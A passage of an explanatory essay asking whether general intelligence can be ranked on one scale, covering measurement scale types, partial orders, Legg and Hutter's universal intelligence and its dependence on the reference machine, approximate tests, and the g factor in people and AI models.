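# Can general intelligence be compared on one scale? Single measures, partial rankings, and capability judged by the actuators an agent needs

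## What it means to compare intelligence on a scale

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem, rather than skill at one. Psychologists have tested people's intelligence since at least 1905, when Alfred Binet devised the first modern test. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now compare machines in the same terms, sometimes on graphs that put mice, people and computer programs on one line. These comparisons all involve claims of the form "A is more intelligent than B", so to interpret them we need to know what would make such a claim true.

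The grammar is that of "A is taller than B", which invites a comparison with height. For any two people, a tape measure shows who is taller and by how many centimetres. Anyone who treats intelligence the same way takes on four claims at once:

- Intelligence exists: the word picks out a real property of people, animals or machines.
- Intelligence is general: the property affects performance on many kinds of task.
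- Intelligence ranks everyone: of any two agents, one is more intelligent or they are equal.
- The ranking has a unit, so that it makes sense to ask how much more intelligent A is.

People who accept some of these claims often reject others. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 definitions. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Anne Anastasi both thought that intelligence exists, but they disagreed about whether it is one general thing. Jensen called it "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", while Anastasi called it "a composite of several functions" that a person needs to survive and advance in a particular culture.

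One can also believe in generality without having a scale for it. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online companion to the book If Anyone Builds It, treats generality as real and a matter of degree. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not play checkers or fetch milk from a shop. The later algorithms behind AlphaGo mastered Go, chess and Atari games, so they were more general, though they could not fetch milk either. But the page acknowledges having no way to quantify "challenges and environments" well enough for a formal definition. Researchers also disagree about how many levels of generality to recognise. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, records one scheme with two levels, narrow and general, and a rival scheme with five.

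In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang (2022) distinguishes ranking from units. Wang points out that if a property has a proper measure, any two things that have it can be compared, because any two numbers can be ordered. But being able to compare things does not imply that a proper measure exists. A comparison may hold for only some pairs, or it may hold for every pair and still have no natural unit.

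### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is anything that takes in information and acts towards a goal. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* lists people, robots, dogs, worms, trading programs and corporations as examples. Its running example is a program that does a household's shopping. Each day the program checks the price of toilet paper and the amount left in the cupboard, then decides how many rolls to order.

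The agent's environment consists of the shops, the prices, the cupboard and the rules that decide what an order does. The agent's goal is to keep the household supplied without overspending. It receives information through sensors, such as the price feed and the stock count. It changes things through actuators, and this program has only one, the command that places an order. A person doing the same job would use their eyes as sensors, and their hands, voice and perhaps a car as actuators. An agent's sensors and actuators together form its interface.

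A command may not produce the intended result. The program may order 12 rolls at $2.10 and receive none because the message was lost, the shop ran out or the price changed. A shopping record therefore depends on the interface and the environment as well as the agent's decisions. Suppose a person can telephone the shop to reserve the last pack, while the program can only click "order". If the person has a better record, the telephone may be the reason. A fair comparison has to state its actuator set, meaning the actuators each agent may use.

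The same difficulty affects tests of animals. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A rat's score therefore depends partly on which sense the tester chose. Wang concludes that a robot with sensors and actuators quite unlike ours could be highly intelligent, and that testing it on human problems would be pointless.

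### Which statements a scale permits

Scales differ in how much information their numbers carry. The classic account is *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote after a British scientific committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether human sensation could be measured. Stevens defines measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. The type of scale depends on how far the numbers could be changed without losing information.

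| Scale | Example | Changes that lose nothing | Strongest statement it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | Any that keep the order | "A is smarter than B" |
| Interval | Celsius | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | "A is smarter than B by as much as B is smarter than C" |
| Ratio | Kelvin, length | Multiplying by a positive number | "A is twice as smart as B" |

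(Stevens also listed a nominal scale, on which numbers serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.)

One thing can be called "twice" another only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity being measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, which is no longer a ratio of two. On the Kelvin scale, which is a ratio scale, the hotter object is only about a tenth hotter.

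Ranking three shoppers from best to worst produces only an ordinal scale, so labeling them 3, 2, 1 or 90, 5, 1 would be equally valid. Money saved is on a ratio scale, so $40 is twice $20. But it doesn't follow that the shopper who saved $40 is twice as intelligent as one who saved $20. There may have been only $45 to save, with the last few dollars by far the hardest to find. Dollars measure the outcome of the task, and using them to measure the shopper's intelligence requires a further argument.

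Stevens classed human intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones, and thought testers did not need to say what zero intelligence would mean. Modern IQ scores fit that description. Test-makers set the average at 100 and fit the scores to a bell curve, usually with a standard deviation of 15 in the United States. An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, because the average of 100 is a convention. Even equal differences in IQ are equal only as distances within a population. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure of machines because it depends on a reference group, which would change with every advance in technology. They look for an absolute measure instead. Wang accepts this dependence. He would define a system's IQ as the percentage of comparable systems it surpasses, knowing that the figure will go out of date as new systems arrive.

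Stevens's scheme is less binding than textbooks sometimes suggest. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal scores, though strictly improper, often leads to fruitful results. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply the scheme today ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. A property can also gain a stronger scale later. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which scratches which, but later tests of hardness give ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. So the present lack of a unit for intelligence does not prove that none is possible, but the burden is on anyone who says "twice as smart" to supply the operation that gives the phrase a meaning.

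### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that many philosophers treat comparison as a relation among three things, in which A is compared with B in respect of some consideration. Two careers may be easy to rank for financial stability but impossible to rank for the sense of purpose they bring. Intelligence is a consideration that itself has many parts, so even calling one agent "smarter" than another may assume too much.

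Suppose the household tries out three shopping agents on three tasks and records how often each succeeds. The percentages are invented.

| Agent | Restocking in time | Finding the lowest price | Planning a week's meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 90 | 70 |

Each row is an agent's capability profile, its list of scores before any averaging. A dominates B, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. We can therefore call A the better shopper without deciding which task matters most. Neither A nor C dominates the other, since A is far ahead on restocking and C is far ahead on prices. A ranking that leaves some pairs incomparable, such as A and C, is a partial order. In a total order, any two agents can be compared.

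The obvious way to impose a total order is to take a weighted average. A large family that lives an hour from the nearest shop cares most about not running out, so it puts half the weight on restocking and a quarter on each of the other tasks. A student with little money who lives above a supermarket puts half the weight on prices instead.

| Weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family (half on restocking) | 72.5 | 60 | 55 |
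| Student (half on prices) | 62.5 | 52.5 | 70 |

C goes from last place to first, though neither household has made a mistake. A stays above B in both rows, and would under any weights that give each task some importance. The order of A and C depends only on the weights. A ranks higher exactly when 60 times the weight on restocking exceeds 40 times the weight on prices plus 10 times the weight on meals. More testing would not help, because a fourth task cannot make A and C comparable by dominance. A single new task at which B beats A would also end A's dominance over B.

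Philosophers disagree about how to describe a pair like A and C. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words such as "healthy", where one person may have the better heart and another the better joints. Some philosophers hold that in such cases neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards saying that one of them is, but that it is vague which. They argue partly from a series of possible people, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. To apply the argument to the shoppers, we could raise C's restocking score one point at a time from 30 to 90. At 90, C dominates A. C plausibly becomes the better shopper overall somewhere before that, but no single point looks like the place where it happens. Blurred boundaries like this usually indicate that a word is vague.

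The dispute matters more for the meaning of "more intelligent" than for measurement, because on both accounts the scores do not determine the order of A and C until someone supplies weights.

Wang expects only a partial order even among versions of his own reasoning program, NARS, since which version does better may depend on the environment and the task. When agents compete, even a single task may not rank them, because A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) includes a formal check for whether three agents fall into a strict order, and calls such an order unrealistic for many environments.

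### The common definition and the choices it leaves open

AI researchers most often start from Legg and Hutter's definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter arrived at it by looking for what the definitions they collected had in common. In most of those, intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, is related to the agent's success at some objective, and depends on how well the agent adapts to different objectives and surroundings.

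Turning this sentence into a scale requires two decisions, and one of them is which goals to count. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward, so choosing the environments also means choosing the goals. For example, two environments with the same shops and prices are different if one rewards the agent for filling a cupboard and the other rewards it for spending little.

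Even when the goal is settled, which of two agents is better at it can depend on how long the tester is prepared to wait. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. If one continues the sum, the explorer draws level at round 640 and stays ahead from then on.

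The other decision is how to combine results from different environments. When there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have equal weight, so some must count for more (Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones). Another choice is whether to count the margin by which one agent beats another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) counts only which agent does better in each environment, much as chess ratings ignore how decisively a game was won. Among the three shoppers, A leads C by 66.7 to 63.3 when tasks are averaged with equal weights, but C leads A by two to one when only task wins are counted.

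*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* addresses a further difficulty, which arises when the scores are on different types of scale. Suppose the meal-planning scores are ratings from the family, in which only the order is meaningful. We could then legitimately change C's 70 to 95 and leave the two 60s alone. This would raise C's average to 71.7, above A's, even though C's meal planning had not changed.

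There are four main positions on what to make of all this.

- One number is possible. Some of its defenders construct the number mathematically, as success averaged over all environments, while others point to patterns in test data, above all the g factor, a single statistical variable behind the correlations among human mental tests.
- General intelligence is not a single quantity at all. *Extended Intelligence* (2022), for instance, argues that agent and context together fix what an agent can do, so that no agent has more or less intelligence in general.
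- Intelligence permits rankings, but only partial ones. Some agents really are more capable than others, as A is than B, and for pairs like A and C there is no further fact to discover.
- Capability shows in how little equipment an agent needs. On this proposal the test is whether the agent can reach a goal with a restricted actuator set, so that a shopper who keeps the household supplied by text message alone has done something that one who needs a car, a telephone and a bank card has not.

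## The view that one number can be defined: performance averaged over all environments

The strongest formal case for a single number is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter based on their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It adds up the reward an agent can expect in each environment that a computer could simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. The total is a scalar measure, meaning a single number for each agent. Unlike an IQ score, it is not defined relative to a population, so a new generation of machines would not change existing agents' scores.

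### The formula

For an agent π (the Greek letter pi), the formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, and the sum runs over every environment μ (mu) in an infinite set.

The agent π is any rule that uses the history so far to choose the next action, with or without an element of chance. Anything can carry out the rule, including a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The environment μ is a rule that uses the history to determine the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is correct. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count can discover the bias and change its guess. The agent is not told the goal and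 has to work it out from the rewards.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect from the environment over its whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. A more common way to keep the total finite is to shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every round of delay. But at 5% per round, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition rather than one for each percentage, so they let the environment determine when rewards arrive, which is early in some environments and late in others.

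K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long, irregular string of zeros and ones has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. Programs need a computer to run on, so the definition must also include a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

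Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer, and an agent that reasons this way will do well on a measure that gives simple environments more weight.

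An intelligent agent will not do well in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes wins the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player says yes, but in round 13 the man shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who had not spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments is meant to keep this kind of luck from being mistaken for intelligence.

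Complexity is also different from difficulty. An intricate environment that pays the maximum whatever the agent does is complex and very easy.

### Which agents score high

Nobody can calculate an exact score, because no program can compute K for every input. But some agents can be ranked by how they work. Deep Blue earns a lot in chess but very little in other environments, so its total is very low. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit basic regularities in almost any environment. A program that remembers the last two rounds does better still, since it can learn patterns such as alternating between two buttons. Looking ahead also helps. In a playground game, resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward every round, while climbing earns nothing but lets the agent slide down for a much larger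 reward. Only an agent that considers the next two rewards together will choose to climb.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the maximum score more or less by construction, because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from its mathematics. No computer could run AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

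They are much less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human sense organs, so they wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

Universal intelligence gives each agent a real-number score, so it puts all agents in a total order. Legg and Hutter present these scores as allowing direct comparison "on a single scale". However, an agent with twice the score is not necessarily twice as intelligent. Some environments give full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that acts at random scores above zero. The weight of those environments affects how far above zero it scores, and also the ratio between any two agents' scores. Similarly, 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero point of the Celsius scale is arbitrary.

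### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. (Real ones would need longer programs.) Their weights are 2⁻³, or 0.125, and 2⁻⁵, or about 0.031. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the more complex one. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1.0.

A's score is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 ≈ 0.116, and B's is 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.031 × 1.0 ≈ 0.094. A is the more intelligent agent, even though B earns more in total, because the environment where A does better has more weight.

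Every programming language makes some things easier to write than others, so an environment with a short program on one reference machine may need a longer one on another. The table shows what happens when the reference machine changes, with the agents and their rewards kept the same and only the complexities changed.

| Complexity of the environment where A does well | Complexity of the environment where B does well | A's score | B's score |
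|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.116 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.041 | 0.141 |

B leads by a wide margin when the two complexities are swapped. A stays ahead only while the environment where it performs better has more than 2.25 times the weight of the other, so lengthening one program by just one bit reverses the order, as the middle row shows.

### How much depends on the reference machine

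A well-known defence of Kolmogorov complexity against this kind of objection is that any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator program. Switching machines can therefore change the complexity of an object by no more than the length of the translator, however large the object is. For a string of a billion bits, a translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters.

This helps universal intelligence much less, because most of the weight falls on environments with very short programs. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that performance on environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives a rough count in which the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would have about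 95% of the weight. A translator of a few hundred bits can reorder such simple environments in any way.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent a computer could run, even one that never does anything, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

AIXI itself can score near the bottom, depending on the reference machine. One can design an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI takes, and full reward forever after any other first action. On some reference machines, this environment has such a short program that it carries 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

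A badly chosen reference machine can also make the agent itself perform badly. AIXI uses a reference machine to judge which environments are likely. Leike and Hutter give it one that makes it think it very likely that departing from a particular policy would end all future reward. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it brings a tolerable reward, and never finds out that departing from it would have been safe. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets every third one right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than someone tossing a coin. An ordinary predictor that starts with a bad assumption recovers after some mistakes, but an agent that acts on one may never try the action that would correct it.

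If every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other, so we can't avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only where it dominates. When two agents would act differently at some point, then for either agent, some environment leads both to that point and rewards only that agent. An excellent chess program doesn't dominate a program that always resigns, because some environment rewards resigning. Among the household's three shopping agents, A dominates B only because the list of tasks is short. Giving all possible problems the same weight doesn't produce a ranking either, because by the no-free-lunch theorem all agents then tie on average.

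### Natural machines and many machines

These proofs show that bad machines exist, but nobody proposes to use one. Leike and Hutter say the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was between simple machines, and they reported that the ranking of their simple example agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

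"Natural" is hard to define. One idea is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard one, but Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement may not exclude much either. In their construction, a machine is rigged so that AIXI obeys a given policy whenever it expects a reward above one in a thousand. This machine can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of about ten bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain a description of the policy, but that can be very short, as with "do nothing". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive the choice from the machines themselves, by giving more probability to those that others can imitate with short programs, but the calculation has no stable solution.

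In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a reference machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments with a list-like structure, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments governed by logical rules. They suggest that anyone who wants a complex reference machine should pick one that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that likely situations have short programs. I think this is the most attractive answer for practical purposes, but it gives up universality, because the number would then measure how well an agent copes with a world like ours.

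Another reply is to test agents on many machines. If we give equal weight to the machines in the first and last rows of the table, B averages 0.117 and A averages 0.078. But any such average requires a choice of weights for the machines, which is the problem Müller could not solve. A stricter tester could accept only rankings that hold on every machine tried. A and B would then be incomparable, and the result would be a partial order instead of a scalar measure. That order would still depend on which machines the tester chose, since almost any agent has an advantage on some machine.

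### What happens to bodies

The formula has no term for a body. The agent sends symbols from a finite list, such as left, right, up and down, and the environment determines what each symbol does. Legg and Hutter regard this as an advantage, because the definition then covers agents with any sensors or actuators. The actuators are therefore part of the environment. For the shopping program, a world in which its only command places an order is one environment, and a world in which a second command telephones the shop is another. Each has its own complexity and weight, and the program's results in both count towards its total.

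We therefore cannot tell from an agent's universal intelligence whether it would manage with fewer actuators. The separate values of V, one for the world with the telephone and one for the world without, contain this information, but it is lost when they are added together.

The score also depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the agent. A calculator built into the agent is part of π and helps wherever arithmetic is useful, while the same calculator on a desk is part of μ and helps only in environments that contain one.

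### An approximate test

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoid computing K by generating programs at random, one bit at a time. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated, so short programs appear more often and a plain average of the agent's results has roughly the right weights. An earlier test that did calculate complexities had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

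The reference machine runs BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, plus a ninth that Legg and Veness added to produce random values. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round. One bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

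They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random, which picks any action.
- Freq, which mostly repeats whichever action has paid best on average and ignores what it observes.
- Q(0), a standard learning method that estimates how well each action pays in each situation.
- Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0).
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

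With 100,000 rounds per environment, the scores rose in the order of this list, as Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer rounds, every learning agent scored lower, but the order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI, which learns slowly, dropped in the ranking. Attempts to modify MC-AIXI to also score highly on short runs failed. So even on one machine, which agent ranks as most intelligent depends on how long the test lasts.

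The agents' order held when the machine's tape used 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, and when reward and observation swapped positions. Larger sets of actions and observations made all the agents learn more slowly. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score, but letting it consider a longer history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Legg and Veness call it one data point in favour of simple, natural machines, and say that others need testing. The agents were also easy to rank, because several are refinements of one another and almost any sensible test would put them in this order. The hard comparisons are between agents with different strengths, such as A and B, where researchers would have no agreed answer to check the test against.

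### Choosing better environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe keep the idea of averaging over environments but object to the environments to which Legg and Hutter's formula gives the most weight. Many of these are very simple, and they don't help tell agents apart because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. The emphasis on simple tasks would also give a low score to a genius who is bad at simple things.

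Their test admits only environments in which the agent's choices can still affect its reward at every point. The environments must also be balanced, meaning that an agent acting at random has an expected reward of zero. In one example, a robot has three buttons, one for each of three cells. A white ball and a black ball lie in different cells, and the robot earns 1 for pressing the button for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's cell and 0 for the empty cell. The first cell holds the white ball more often than the black one, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing either of the other buttons averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages zero. A robot that looks before it presses can earn 1 every time.

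They replace K with the length of the program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, a sum that a computer can calculate. They also take the agent's speed into account, which complicates the scoring. If rewards accumulate over an hour, a fast agent that is barely better than random can beat a slow and careful one. If the test averages rewards instead, an agent can act at random until it happens to be ahead, and then stop. To prevent this, they count fewer of the past rewards the longer an agent is idle.

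Simple environments reveal little about able agents, and complex ones take a long time and reveal little about weak agents. So the test adapts to the agent, starting with very simple problems and short time slots. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Computerised tests for people adapt in a similar way, but they take the difficulty of each question from earlier examinees' results, whereas this test takes it from the theory.

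The same paper illustrates what any such score leaves out by plotting the rewards of four imaginary agents against the complexity of the environment. If the agents are ranked by their rewards in the most complex environments, three of them tie and agent 2 comes last, but under Legg and Hutter's weights agent 2 comes second. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe remark that each curve contains a lot of information that is difficult to summarise in one number.

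According to Legg and Veness, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found in 2011 that humans did no better than a simple Q-learning program on interactive tests of this general type. Legg and Veness suspect that the small, randomly structured environments suited algorithms better than people. They may well be right, and if so, a measure can be free of deliberate human bias and still favour one kind of agent.

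### Choosing the goals and counting the cost

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes a version of the formula called pragmatic general intelligence. It separates goals from environments and lets the tester choose how much weight to give each environment and each goal within it. The weights no longer need to come from program lengths, so the score doesn't depend on a reference machine, but the tester is left to decide which goals matter. If the two environments in the worked example have equal weight, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.75.

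Goertzel also proposes an efficient version, which divides the agent's success at each goal by the computing effort it took. If A uses 5 units of computation in each environment and B uses 10, A scores 0.1 and B 0.075, which puts A ahead again. Legg and Hutter had already rejected this kind of adjustment. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a valuable but separate property. Dividing by effort also means that an agent that achieves almost nothing can get an excellent score if it uses little enough computation. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids this by treating low resource use as one of several objectives, without combining them.

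Goertzel measures breadth separately from success. Roughly, an agent is broad if its success is spread evenly over many contexts. In the worked example, with equal weights and equal effort, A's breadth is 0.47 bits and B's is 0.92. An agent that earned only 0.1 in both environments would have a breadth of 1 bit, the maximum for two environments, despite doing badly in each. Hernández-Orallo has since proposed a separate measure of generality. Goertzel does not think any of these numbers measures intelligence as a whole. He regards intelligence as open-ended, and skill at achieving goals as only one aspect of it.

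The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. If two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred rounds and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent, provided that both started with the same relevant knowledge and experience. Deep Blue would do badly on this measure too, because its programmers supplied its skill at chess. Universal intelligence already gives fast learners higher scores, since slow learners miss early rewards, but it doesn't lower the score for built-in knowledge.

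Chollet measures efficiency over a stated range of tasks rather than all possible environments. He argues that a useful test should concentrate on tasks that people can do and assume only the basic knowledge that people share. His ARC puzzles, which later became the ARC-AGI benchmarks, are an attempt at such a test. To apply his definition exactly, a tester would have to know how much relevant knowledge and practice each agent brought to the task. The tester can count the games played by a program that learns one board game from scratch, but it is very hard to say which tasks are new to a language model trained on a large part of the public internet.

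## The view that one number fits the data: common factors in people and AI models

Universal intelligence and its rivals start with a definition and then look for a way to measure it. Psychologists have mostly started with test scores instead, giving many people many different tests and checking whether the scores correlate. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, one number per person predicts a lot about all their scores. That is a reason to use the number even if nobody can say exactly what it measures.

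Scores don't have to behave this way. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that they have no linear relationship, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Among the household's three shopping agents, the correlation between restocking in time and finding the lowest price is −0.87, because C is the worst at restocking and the best at prices. A single score for "shopping ability" would summarize these agents poorly. The empirical case for a scale is that in people, and now in AI models, scores on different tasks tend to rise together.

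### How to extract a common factor

Suppose a large group of people takes k tests. To give each test equal influence, we rescale its scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance measures how spread out scores are). The k tests then have a total variance of k.

Next we find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on until there are k components.

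If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best choice is to weight all the tests equally, and the sum has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance gives the share that the first component explains:

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For ten tests at r = 0.5, the share is 5.5/10, or 55%. At r = 0 it is 10%, which is no more than any one test contributes.

A first component therefore exists even when the tests have nothing in common, so finding one is weak evidence of a common factor. It also explains a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance in four tests but only 50.5% in a hundred.

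Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They generate thousands of random datasets the same size as the real one, extract components from each, and keep a real component only if it explains more variance than, say, 95% of its random counterparts.

Factor analysis is closely related to this method but models only the variance the tests share, leaving out what is specific to each test. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, a single common factor accounts for 50% of the variance instead of 55%.

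### What the g factor shows about people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain this. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and g's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. Researchers have found similar factors in dogs, deer and orangutans.

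Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews further evidence that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, and that it depends surprisingly little on the choice of tests. When researchers extract g from separate sets of tests, designed by different people to measure different abilities, the results correlate above 0.95.

The family and the student disagreed about which shopping agent was best because the agents' strengths traded off against each other. When all the tests correlate positively, the choice of weights matters much less. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.5, and one tester uses five of them while another uses the other five. Their totals will still correlate at 0.83. If the ten tests were uncorrelated, the totals would be too.

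But g describes differences between people, not how able they are. Rescaling the scores removes their average, so if everyone improved by ten points on every test, the analysis would produce the same g. Abilities that everyone has don't contribute to g either. Nearly everyone can recognise a chair from an unfamiliar angle, and people differ so little in this ability that it hardly affects g, even though AI researchers took decades to achieve it with machines.

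At least half of the variance in test scores usually lies outside g. Some of it comes from broad abilities, such as acquired knowledge or reasoning about unfamiliar problems, each of which affects some tests more than others. So two people with the same g can have quite different capability profiles.

The existence of g doesn't establish what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces the pattern. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested processing speed or a particular network in the brain. The evidence for the pattern is much stronger than for any of these explanations.

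### Whether g continues beyond the human range

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a measure of differences between people but considers it "completely irrelevant to AI" (in a statement published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*). Pinker compares g to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a more powerful engine may well have a better suspension and sound system too, so a single rating can help buyers. But the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and extrapolating it to an imaginary supervehicle won't help anyone build one.

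Pinker also points out that if superintelligence meant a very high IQ score, we would have had it since the 1970s. A few lines of code could recall digit strings far better than any person, and early AI programs could beat people at vocabulary questions and visual pattern puzzles, but none of this helped with driving a car or curing cancer.

Aaronson credits the best-known reply in this exchange to the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker accepts that g is statistically sound, and g correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. It therefore seems reasonable to suppose that g tracks something that would still make sense well beyond the highest human level, though not to infinity. Aaronson adds that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and limited energy all restricted the size of the human brain. Evolution also didn't select the brain for skill at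 algebraic number theory, so we have little reason to think that people are near the limit of what is possible.

Aaronson's argument makes it plausible that something could reason much better than any person. But a single scale also requires the abilities that go together in people to go together in machines. They clearly did not in Pinker's digit-recalling programs, but programmers wrote those for particular tests, and it would be surprising if they were good at others. It would be fairer to examine machines built to do many things.

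### How many small causes can produce one factor

Constantin's suggestion makes the most sense if g reflects one underlying property that a machine could have more of. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores can arise without any such property.

Suppose the mind has 100 small abilities that are uncorrelated across people. Each test draws on a random 50 of them, and a person's score is the sum of those 50. Any two tests will share about 25 abilities, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests will produce a first component that explains about 55% of the variance, just as they would if the correlations had a single cause, even though nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to g.

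According to another explanation of this kind, called mutualism, abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well picks up more general knowledge, which makes the next book easier to read.

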